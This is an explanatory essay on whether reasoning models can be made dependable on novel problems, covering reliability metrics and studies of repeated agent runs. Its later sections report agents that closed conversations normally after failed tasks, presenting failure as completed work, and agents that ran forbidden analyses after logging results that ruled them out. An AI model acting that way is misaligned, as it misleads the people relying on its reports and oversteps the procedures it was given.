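# Can AI that solves new problems only some of the time be made dependable on them, and what evidence would show it?

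## The question and the measures it needs

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives an answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models have since solved a few problems that no person had solved, but they still fail some that most people find easy. They can also fail a problem that they solved before. Some researchers expect more training and computation to make this patchy ability dependable, while others expect the approach to reach a limit that refinement will not remove.

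OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and said that it had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller sibling, meaning that Sol had run the later stages of that model's training by itself. According to the blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Sol was also "playing around with Erdős problems", the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions on which, by Alberto's account, people reliably score above 90%. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September and solved two of the 68 open problems in a test called FrontierMath Erdős, with proofs that the proof-checking program Lean accepted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the puzzle games, depending on its harness, the software that feeds a model observations,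 keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

So Sol's 7.8% was not a permanent limit. It is harder to tell whether Astra's 99.9% reflects a general ability, because the score doesn't show how Astra would do on a kind of game that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

### How a reasoning model comes by its answers

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it predicts each next fragment well from the fragments before it. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, described how he pictures such a model in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post for ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. He thinks of it as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves the program that fits, and the model runs it. If this is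 right, a base model can reach any level of skill on tasks its training text covers richly, but it can't solve a problem that no stored program fits. Chollet called this a mental model, and it should be treated only as one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes next. The model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on code. Training then makes the kind of working that led to accepted answers more likely. Mathematics and programming offer plenty of such checks. For looser tasks such as planning, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) supposed that OpenAI had used human labels instead, though OpenAI had published few details. The method also needs the model to succeed at least occasionally. If the model never solves a problem, every attempt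 earns zero reward, so training has no basis for making one attempt more likely than another.

Test-time reasoning is the computation a model does on a problem after receiving it. It can be one long chain of thought (the written working), several separate attempts from which the system picks, or a search that drops bad lines of reasoning and goes back. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, it used two settings, with 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle. ARC Prize argued that test-time reasoning helps with new problems because written intermediate steps let a model combine stored pieces into a procedure it did not have before, whereas a single pass can only reapply what the model has stored. Chollet suggested that o3 searched over many possible chains of thought while another model judged them, but he called this speculation.

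Chance also affects this stage, because a model normally draws each next fragment of text at random from the likely candidates. One early fragment can change the rest of a long chain of thought, so the same model can get the same problem right once and wrong the next time.

### What "novel" can mean

A photograph of a cat is new to an image classifier that has never processed it. A game whose rules nobody has explained is also new, but to a very different degree. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) separates two questions that the word "novel" combines.

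Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that are also new to its developer. He calls the ability to handle the first kind system-centric generalization, and the ability to handle the second developer-aware generalization. The distinction matters because a developer who knows what is coming can build the answer in. In Chollet's example, an engineer studies a set of sample images and writes fixed rules for sorting them. The program learns nothing, but it may still do well on further images of the same sort because the engineer worked out the rules.

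The other question is how much a new problem differs from familiar ones, which Chollet describes as a spectrum. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every position is at the bottom. It does not generalize at all, because nothing in the game is uncertain for it. Local generalization covers new examples of a well-defined task after dense training on that task, such as telling unseen cats from unseen dogs. He calls this adapting to "known unknowns". Broad generalization covers a whole category of tasks without further human help, including situations the makers could not foresee. A robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee would have it. Extreme generalization covers tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 he credited only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, with this ability.

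For reasoning models, it is enough to distinguish three cases: a new instance of a known kind of problem, a new kind of problem, and a kind that the developers had not foreseen. A task family is a group of tasks that share a format and underlying rules. A new problem from a family that the model trained on is only a new instance. The first-exposure score is the model's score on a task family that the developers had not seen when they trained it, so it measures the third case, which is the most demanding.

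Real tests usually mix the new with the familiar. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 of December 2024 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The hidden puzzles were new to o3 and each had its own rule to work out, but the format was familiar to both the model and its makers. Adding more tasks to a test does not solve this problem. Chollet objected in 2019 that large multi-task benchmarks published their tasks in advance, so developers could practise for each one. A test of unforeseen problems also stops being one once it is published, because developers can then prepare for it. In a post of February 2026, which a commenter quoted in a forum thread with intenex, Chollet expected ARC-AGI-3 scores to "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted it directly.

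### Inconsistent across runs, inconsistent across tasks

The solve probability is the chance that a system solves a given task in one run. It depends on the whole system, including the harness and computing budget. Astra's two scores on the same set of games show how much the harness can matter.

A system with a solve probability of 0.6 on a task will succeed in about six of every ten runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of models that operate a computer for a user, examines three possible causes of this inconsistency. The model's sampling and the software environment both involve chance. The instruction may be ambiguous, so the model may interpret it differently in different runs. The model may also choose a different plan each time.

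A system can also be inconsistent across tasks, with a solve probability close to 1 on one task and close to 0 on another that looks no harder. Its result on each task is repeatable. In the o3 results, for example, about 9% of the public puzzles stayed unsolved even with heavy computation, although ARC Prize noted that people find them straightforward. Whether one task is harder than another depends on the measure of difficulty, which in practice is usually how hard people find it. A machine that has difficulty with different tasks than people do will look erratic by that measure, even if its failures follow a rule.

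Running a task again, or taking a vote over several runs, can help when results vary between runs, but not when every run fails. The usual benchmark score combines both kinds of failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

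### Three outcomes and who expects them

According to the refinement view, further training or scaling of current test-time reasoning will make it dependable on new kinds of problem. If this is right, then as models improve, first-exposure scores should rise from one unseen task family to the next, and repeated runs on those families should agree more often on the right answer. Both should happen without any training on those families.

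According to the ceiling view, the approach has a limit on new kinds of problems that taking it further will not remove. If so, models' scores on first exposure to such problems would level off well below their scores on familiar work, and some tasks that people find easy would stay unsolved however long the models reasoned and however many attempts they made.

Local reliability is the outcome in between. The system becomes dependable on the kinds of task its developers trained it for but is undependable again on each new kind. Its scores would start low on each new family of tasks and rise to near perfect once the developers had worked on that family. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a small instance from March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness for one game environment, scored 97.1% there and 0% on an unfamiliar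 one. The preparation was in the harness rather than in training, but the scores fit the same pattern.

Local reliability and the ceiling view would differ on only one point if the starting score on new families never rose, however many families the developers had already covered. There would then be a ceiling on new kinds of problem, and the remaining dispute would be whether targeted training can make AI reliable on each family in turn. That dispute would still matter a great deal in practice, since a company that can train for every kind of work it sells may not care much about how its AI performs on first exposure.

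Chollet is the best-known sceptic here, but his statements do not consistently fit any one of the three outcomes. In December 2024 he called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but wrote in the same post that "o3 still fails on some very easy tasks", which he took as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. He also gave two reasons why o3's method might have a limit. The first is that a chain of thought is written in ordinary language, so the system cannot run it to see whether it works. Another model has to judge it, and that judgment may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. The second is that o3, as he understood it, depended on human-made examples of reasoning, whereas a game-playing program such as AlphaZero had taught itself. But he added that nobody yet knew how far the approach would scale.

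A year later, the abstract of Chollet's talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) opened with the claim that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". This describes a limit on base models and leaves room for progress through test-time reasoning, so people who quote it against reasoning models apply it too broadly. In spring 2026, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. His statement about ARC-AGI-3 is in tension with his February remark. If scores rise fast whenever laboratories target the test, a fast rise alone is not enough to distinguish general progress from local reliability.

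The rise came within months. Pixel Magazine reports, at second hand, that Chollet now says progress is twice as fast as he had expected and has moved his forecast of AGI earlier. He also reviewed ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* before it appeared. The post credits Astra with "meaningful progress towards generalization", declines to call it AGI, and points out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic mechanics and fixed goals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, reacted similarly on the day of the release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He found the system impressive, called the robustness of its new ability the main unknown, and suspected that it would do best where answers can be checked and run into many problems on open-ended work. That is close to a forecast of local reliability, with the system dependable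 only on tasks whose answers can be checked.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, measures progress in dependability by "nines", the digits in the success rate: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. "Every single nine is the same amount of work", he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. By his own rough count, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. If he is right, each equal portion of work cuts the failure rate to a tenth, so dependability can keep improving, though the failure rate never reaches zero. It also follows that a good demonstration doesn't mean the job is nearly done.

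Patel's objection to Karpathy is the most explicit argument for the refinement view in this group. He argued that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, so that a car could cope with, say, somebody waving it down, and that language models already have these abilities. Using one in a new line of work might then be like moving a finished self-driving car to another city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy granted that the models have a more general intelligence than any driving system, but said that they are still fallible and full of gaps, and that he did not think generalization comes "completely out of the box". They disagree about how much ability transfers from one kind of task to another, and first-exposure scores are direct evidence on that question.

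In *New Paper*, a blog post with their colleague Stephan Rabanser, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Karpathy that the step from 90% to 99% will probably be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. The three want three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) for unsupervised work with high stakes, and they do not think that agents built on language models are on track for that. A straight line through their own data would put agents at full reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each further nine to be about as hard as the last, though they have not measured this. They take no side on the central question of whether general methods such as reinforcement learning and more test-time computation will improve every dimension of reliability at once, or whether each dimension will need its own painstaking work.

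AI laboratories tend to make the optimistic case as a claim about what models can do now. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", citing its score of 99.9% with the harness that kept its earlier reasoning between requests. Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further and said of AGI in general, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which quotes him, objects that he named no definition, test or threshold. If Brockman is right, models should already be dependable on kinds of problem they have not met, and we can check whether they are. Neither statement is a forecast that training will make them so.

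### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Looking for it takes more than one number. Write p for the solve probability of a system on one task. Three measures build on it:

- pass@1 is the average of p over all the tasks in a set. It is the ordinary benchmark score.
- pass@k is the share of tasks that the system solves at least once in k runs. For one task the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k is the share of tasks that the system solves in all of k runs. For one task the chance is p^k.

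The three measures are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises, so the gap between them shows how much the outcome depends on the run. pass@k suits tasks such as searching for a proof, where answers are easy to check and one good one is enough, while pass^k suits a bank or a hospital that needs every run to work. pass^k also shows how much each of Karpathy's nines improves reliability over repeated runs. A system with p = 0.9 on every task gets all ten of ten runs right on only 35% of tasks, compared with 90% at p = 0.99 and 99% at p = 0.999.

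Nobody can observe p directly. An experimenter runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The standard estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and the experimenter averages it over the tasks. With 6 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, it is 20/120, or about 17%. The more obvious method, raising the observed success rate to the power k, gives 0.6³, or about 22%, and on average this method flatters the system. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which subtracts the groups in which every run failed. Here that is 1 − 4/120, or about 97%.

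### Three systems with the same score

Three hypothetical systems each have a pass@1 of 60% on the same set of tasks. System A has a solve probability of 0.6 on every task. System B always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. System C always solves half of the tasks, solves another 20% of them half the time, and never solves the other 30%.

| System | pass@1 | pass^10 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
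| A | 60% | 0.6% | 99.99% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 60% | about 50% | about 70% |

A and B have the same leaderboard score but behave very differently in use. A can do almost every task within ten attempts, but nobody can trust it with anything that has to work ten times in a row. B is as dependable as a calculator on the tasks it does well, so a customer who knows which tasks those are can build on it.

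They also differ in what more training could plausibly do for them. A is the promising case because every task in the set yields both accepted and rejected attempts, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can learn from all of them and need only make the successes more frequent. Where answers are easy to check, A may not need the training at all, since ten attempts with a check will nearly always produce a correct answer. For B, more attempts achieve nothing, and reinforcement learning on the 40% of tasks it fails can't help because there are no successes to reward. B would need practice on easier related tasks, a better base model, or skills that carry over from other training. Such help may well come, but it would give B new abilities rather than make its existing ones more reliable.

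C falls under both descriptions. Training could make it dependable on its coin-flip tasks and lift its pass@1 from 60% to 70%. Its score would then stop rising unless it became able to solve some of the remaining 30%. B's pass@1 would also rise from 60% to 70% if a better base model let it solve a quarter of the tasks that had defeated it, which is a tenth of the whole set. Pass@1 therefore can't distinguish greater reliability on tasks a model could already solve from an ability to solve new ones, and the refinement and ceiling views depend on that distinction.

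Results from ARC-AGI-3 hint that current models have a shape more like B than A. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that a model might finish a game but need far more moves than a person. With Astra, it saw something closer to all or nothing, in that once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally needs about as many moves as people do. This evidence is indirect because ARC Prize counted moves and did not measure agreement between repeated runs.

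Ten failures in ten runs do not establish that a system never solves a task. At the usual 95% level, they are compatible with any solve probability up to about 26%. A system that solves a task once in a hundred runs on average will fail all ten runs about 90% of the time. Telling a B from a system that has a small chance of solving each of many tasks therefore takes a great many runs.

### Outcome consistency

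Rabanser and colleagues also use a measure they call outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. The formula comes from dividing the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), by its maximum, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, and subtracting the result from 1. A task contributes 0 if the system solves it half the time and 1 if the system always solves it.

A task that the system never solves also scores 1, because (2 × 0 − 1)² is 1. A system that fails every task on every attempt therefore has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend this because they want reliability to be independent of capability, but it makes the figure of little use without pass@1. Of the three imaginary systems, A scores 0.04, B scores 1 and C scores 0.8.

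When pass@1 is fixed at m, the total variance in outcomes is also fixed at m(1 − m), which is 0.24 for a pass@1 of 60%. Outcome consistency reflects how that total divides into variance between runs of the same task and variance between tasks. For A, all 0.24 lies between runs; for B, all of it lies between tasks; and for C, 0.05 lies between runs and 0.19 between tasks. A model whose average stays the same can therefore become steadier from run to run only by becoming more uneven from task to task, and a developer who reports the greater steadiness as a gain in dependability leaves out that unevenness. The variance between tasks also includes ordinary differences in difficulty, so it shows troubling inconsistency only when the tasks are about equally hard.

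Using few runs also inflates the measure. The experimenter must use the observed success rate in place of p, which raises the expected result by 4p(1 − p)/K when each task is run K times. With five runs, a system with a 50% chance of success on every task will score about 0.2 when its true value is 0, and system A will score about 0.23 instead of 0.04.

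## Repeated runs of the same task

Telling apart the three hypothetical systems with a pass@1 of 60% requires running them many times on the same tasks. Several groups have done this with real models. In one of the most thorough experiments, reported in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 18 models twenty times on each of 507 office tasks.

### Twenty runs of 507 office tasks

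The tasks form a benchmark called Thinkingbox and are set in five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, and the internal helpdesks of a bank and a consultancy. In each task, the model exchanges messages with a customer or employee, played by a smaller model. It uses software tools to look up and change records in the company's database, and it must follow the company's policy manual. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. The run passes only if every required change is there and nothing else has changed. For 30 of the tasks, a model also checks the final message.

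In one task, a newly promoted bank employee asks for more access to an admin panel. The bank's policy is to handle a change of access level as a new access request. In a failed run that Li and colleagues describe, the agent correctly checked the employee's role and current access but then tried to grant the higher level directly. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access to that application, and the agent did not recover. Tool errors, failed preconditions and failed lookups that the agent did not recover from account for about 80% of failed runs, averaged over the models.

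The last three columns of this table count the tasks by their results over the twenty runs. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 79.09% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 91.12% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
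| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 86.79% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 71.01% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 93.89% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 89.35% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

Opus 5 solved 241 of the 507 tasks in all twenty runs and 106 in none. If it had the same 66.5% chance of solving every task on each run, its chance of solving a given task all twenty times would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%, so it would probably not do this on any of the 507 tasks. It would almost certainly not fail any task all twenty times either. The 106 tasks it never solved account for 2,120 of its roughly 3,400 failed runs, or 62%.

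Astra's failures are even more concentrated, and 70% of them were on the 147 tasks it never solved. Kimi-K3's pass@1 differs from Astra's by one point, which is well within the margin of error, but only 14% of Kimi-K3's failures were on tasks it never solved. It solved 408 tasks in some runs and failed them in others. An office that used Astra could learn over time which requests not to give it. This would be much harder with Kimi-K3, since most requests might either succeed or fail.

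The reported pass^20 figures are slightly higher than the share of tasks solved in all twenty runs. Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task solved 19 times out of 20 still counts as 0.36 of a task. They preferred this to the standard estimate, which with twenty runs scores a task zero if one run fails and so hardly separates the weaker models. Kimi-K3 solved 13.4% of the tasks in all twenty runs, and Astra solved 45.6%. The reported figure for Opus 5 exactly equals the share of tasks it solved every time, which suggests that Li and colleagues computed it differently from the others. The counts in the last three columns do not have this problem.

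Twenty runs can't establish high reliability either. At the usual 95% confidence level, twenty successes in a row are compatible with a solve probability as low as 86%, which is below the 90% that counts as one of Karpathy's nines, and twenty failures are compatible with a probability as high as 14%.

### What training could do with each pattern

Kimi-K3 solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once in twenty runs. If training made it succeed every time on those tasks and changed nothing else, its pass@1 would rise from 57% to 94%. The same improvement would raise Opus 5 only to 79% and Astra only to 71%. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would also have more tasks to learn from with Kimi-K3, which produced both accepted and rejected attempts on 408 tasks, compared with 129 for Astra. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned smaller open models in the same sandbox, they left out tasks that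 the model solved nearly always or nearly never.

So the model that looks much less dependable than Astra today has the most to gain from more consistently solving the tasks it already solves some of the time. Opus 5 and Astra have fewer such tasks left, so to improve much further they would have to start solving some that they now rarely or never solve.

Most of the tasks that Astra and Opus 5 never solved are possible. Kimi-K3 left only 31 tasks unsolved, so it solved at least 116 of the 147 that Astra never solved and at least 75 of the 106 that Opus 5 never solved. A more consistent model may fail these tasks because it repeats the same mistake. If Astra always interprets a passage of the policy manual in one way and the correct final state requires the other, it will fail all twenty runs, while a more erratic model will sometimes pass. Li and colleagues checked every task by hand and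 revised or removed those whose policy supported conflicting outcomes, which makes ambiguity less likely but doesn't exclude it. If repeated misreadings explain many of the failures, clearer instructions might fix some of them without any new ability.

Successive models from the same company changed in two different ways. The newer Kimi and Claude Opus models could solve more tasks and solved them more consistently. From Kimi-K2.6 to Kimi-K3, the number of tasks never solved fell from 80 to 31 and the number always solved rose from 16 to 68. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the number never solved fell from 222 to 106 and the number always solved rose from 70 to 241. (Opus 4.6 scored only 32%, against 59% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6, so the setup may have hurt it.) From GPT-5.4 to Astra, OpenAI's models became more consistent in failure as well as in success. The number of tasks always solved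 rose from 128 to 231, but the number never solved also rose, from 45 to 147, and pass@1 fell by seven points.

Li and colleagues ran the commercial models at medium reasoning effort, mostly with a limit of 4,096 tokens (fragments of text) on each reply, in a harness that the models' developers had not designed. Other settings could change both Astra's average and the number of tasks it never solves, so these results are not enough to conclude that Astra is the less able model.

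The models' success rates also vary from one company to the next. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 82% of its runs for the online shop but 41% of those for the bank's helpdesk. Opus 5 scored 81% for the shop and 50% for hotel bookings, and xAI's Grok-4.3 scored 44% for the shop and less than 3% for both the bank and the insurer. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may know standard shop procedures better. That would be a small case of local reliability, since the harness and the general form of the tasks are the same throughout. Task length doesn't explain the gap between the shop and the insurer, because tasks for both take four to five actions on average. But the shop's policy manual has 945 words and the insurer's has 2,471, so the insurer's tasks may involve more rules.

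### Failures that look like successes

A pass@20 of 94% would help an office only if someone could tell which runs had worked. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed runs from 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed something in the records and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool call had also returned no explicit error. An employee who read only the agent's closing message would mistake many of these failures for finished work.

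An office also cannot retry a failed task as if nothing had happened. The sandbox restores the database before each run, but a real agent that refunds the wrong order has already moved the money. Kimi-K3's apparent advantage therefore depends on training that nobody outside its developer, Moonshot AI, can count on.

### Where the variation comes from

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* examines chance, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan as causes of inconsistency. Thinkingbox does not separate these causes. Li and colleagues ran most of the models at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature sets how random the sampling is). The simulated user's replies also varied from run to run, so two runs of the same task could involve slightly different conversations.

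To see how much trouble the simulated user caused, Li and colleagues had two other models check about 19,000 of its replies for claims it had no basis for. The models flagged 6.3%, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies. The flagged share was 10.4% in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.7% in those with Opus 5, so the simulated user may have added to GPT-5.4's inconsistency. But it doesn't explain the general pattern, because Qwen3.8-27B had a rate of 2.0%, close to that of Opus 5, and still solved 415 tasks only some of the time.

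Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton did this wherever the provider allowed it, and their agents still succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely next fragment of text. But a busy server groups requests differently from one moment to the next, which changes the order in which it adds long lists of rounded numbers and so slightly changes the totals. When two fragments are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the run may then differ.

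### Two years of models

The Princeton study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on each of the tasks they selected from two benchmarks. They took 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. They also used τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers, but only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that had passed an independent check for errors.

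Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability score by averaging three parts: consistency, robustness to disturbances such as failed tools or reworded instructions, and predictability, which is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months, this score rose only a little while accuracy rose a great deal. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's tighter structure makes consistent behaviour easier, but note that other differences between the benchmarks may matter too.

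Part of this flat trend comes from how Rabanser and colleagues built the score. Most models already coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, so those two measures, which make up two ninths of the total, had little room to rise. An agent also loses points for consistency if it takes different steps or uses different amounts of computation on each run, even if it always succeeds. A hospital or a bank might want that kind of consistency because it makes the agent easier to audit. Outcome consistency is more relevant to whether AI can be made to solve problems dependably, and they found that it too remained low across all the models.

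More surprisingly, they found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and therefore varies more. This is plausible, and it fits their finding that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. But a simpler explanation is that outcome consistency is as high for constant failure as for constant success, so a weak model can score very well. In Thinkingbox, MiniMax-M2.5 failed 504 of the 507 tasks in all twenty runs, which would give it an outcome consistency above 0.99.

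Reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable models that answer without written working, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. This modestly supports the refinement view, since it suggests that test-time reasoning improves both.

#### Can an agent tell when it has failed?

An unreliable agent is much more useful if it can tell which of its answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after every task, then assessed the calibration and discrimination of its replies. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Its discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

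An agent can have good calibration but poor discrimination. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help users choose which answers to check. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, and Anthropic's models did especially well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

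If a plan to get dependability from repeated attempts has no independent check, the system has to pick out its own good runs. This requires discrimination, the ability to tell good runs from bad ones, and better calibration will not make up for the lack of it.

#### How far the Princeton results reach

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another harness might have given quite different results. They ran the agents at temperature zero, which may have made them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Using five runs per task also inflates the measured outcome consistency.

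The list of models ends with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, before Opus 5 and Astra. On Thinkingbox, Astra gave the same result in all twenty runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, compared with 173 for GPT-5.4, which suggests that consistency has improved since. The tasks are different, so this doesn't contradict the Princeton finding, but it is a reason not to extend the finding to later models without new measurements.

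Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study, despite the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails is reliable, but current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can still differ greatly in reliability. For example, Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1, but Astra solved 231 tasks in every run and Kimi-K3 solved 68.

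The objection has some force at high accuracy, because there are fewer failures to distribute among tasks. But the average settles the matter only when it is very high. A model with a pass@1 of 95% would solve only 36% of tasks in all twenty runs if every task had the same solve probability, but 95% if it always failed the same 5% of tasks and solved the rest every time.

### Coding and data analysis

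The same gap appears in other kinds of work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks written by professional software engineers. The agents had to answer questions about a large body of code, write tests for it, or reorganise it without changing what it does. Each agent attempted each task three times. The share of tasks solved all three times was a third to a half of the share solved at least once.

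Here too, failures are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding harness, had a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^3 would have been about 8%. In a minimal harness with only a command line, its pass@1 was 38.0% and its pass^3 was 28.9%. OpenAI's harness therefore raised the average by 5.5 points but raised the share of tasks solved every time by only 0.3 points. With three runs per task, the difference between these gains could be due to chance, and for Claude Opus 4.7 a richer harness raised both figures by two to three points.

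Language models graded part of this work, so some of the inconsistency could come from the grading. Raghavendra and colleagues had the grader judge the same 30 answers five times, and it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the points it checked. The grader was very consistent, but a task can depend on more than ten such points, and one changed verdict is enough to turn a pass into a failure.

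*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a kind of decision in factory data analysis that most models almost never get right. Its 97 tasks follow a standard quality-control method in which each analysis is valid only if an earlier check has passed. For example, a common measure of how well a process meets its specifications is meaningless if the process is unstable, so an agent that discovers instability should first look for its cause. Eighteen of the tasks require the agent to change its plan in this way.

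Peng and colleagues gave 13 models three attempts at each task. On the 18 tasks where the instability ruled out a measure, 11 of the models got no task right in all three attempts, and the best model got two right in all three. In 216 of the 234 first attempts at these tasks, the agent computed the measure anyway. The agents could usually do the statistics, but across all the tasks they made 548 errors at points where they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of these, the agent ran the forbidden analysis after correctly calculating and logging the result that ruled it out.

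Peng and colleagues count any forbidden computation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Quality-control experts who examined a sample of the reports were more lenient. They estimated that, in its reports, the agent acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where it should have stopped or changed course. That is still a high rate for work a factory might rely on.

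The failures also depended on what the agents had been told. When the instructions said that a justified stop would count as finishing the task, Astra's share of correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%. Its share of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%, so part of the gain came from stopping too often. In a separate set of 16 genetics tasks, with instructions that stated the rules and their consequences, three OpenAI models made 62 of 72 stopping decisions correctly. Those tasks also differed in many other ways, so the instructions may not fully explain the result. Still, a model that fails a task every time may be able to do it but have misunderstood it. This could also be true of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved in Thinkingbox.

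### The same task is usually a familiar kind of task

Refunds, hotel bookings, software tests and factory control charts are ordinary work that AI companies have good reason to train their models to do. Since 2024, a well-known public benchmark has covered customer-service agents that have tools and a policy manual. Thinkingbox's customers and orders were new, but in most respects its tasks were new instances of known kinds of problem. None of these studies reports a first-exposure score.

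The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the three outcomes. The refinement view predicts that the number of always-solved tasks will keep rising from one release to the next, but so does local reliability, under which models become dependable on exactly this sort of work. The tasks that a model never solves are weak evidence for the ceiling view, because other models have solved most of them. Only repeated runs on a task family that the developers had not seen would separate these explanations.

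Even on familiar work, twenty successful runs show only that a model can repeat its performance on one exact task. Thinkingbox starts every run of a task with the same request and the same records. A model could learn a procedure that happens to fit those details, pass every run, and still fail if a name, a number or a rule changed.

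## Altered versions of problems a model can solve

To find out how much a model depends on such details, researchers change a problem it solves and check whether it still succeeds. They may change something that should not matter, such as the names, the wording or an irrelevant sentence. Or they may raise one source of difficulty in steps by adding a condition, requiring more moves, or combining known rules in a new way.

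### One problem and two variants

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a word problem about a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call therefore costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31.

Suppose a variant mentions that the caller walked five minutes to the phone booth. The answer is still $31. A model that adds those five minutes to the call has probably learned to use every number in a word problem.

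In a harder variant by Mirzadeh and colleagues, the price falls again after 25 minutes, to $0.30. The answer is now 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A model that solves the original but fails this variant may have learned to handle one price change but not the general method of charging each stretch of time at its own rate. It may also have made an arithmetic mistake, since there is more to calculate, so the experimenter needs to read the working.

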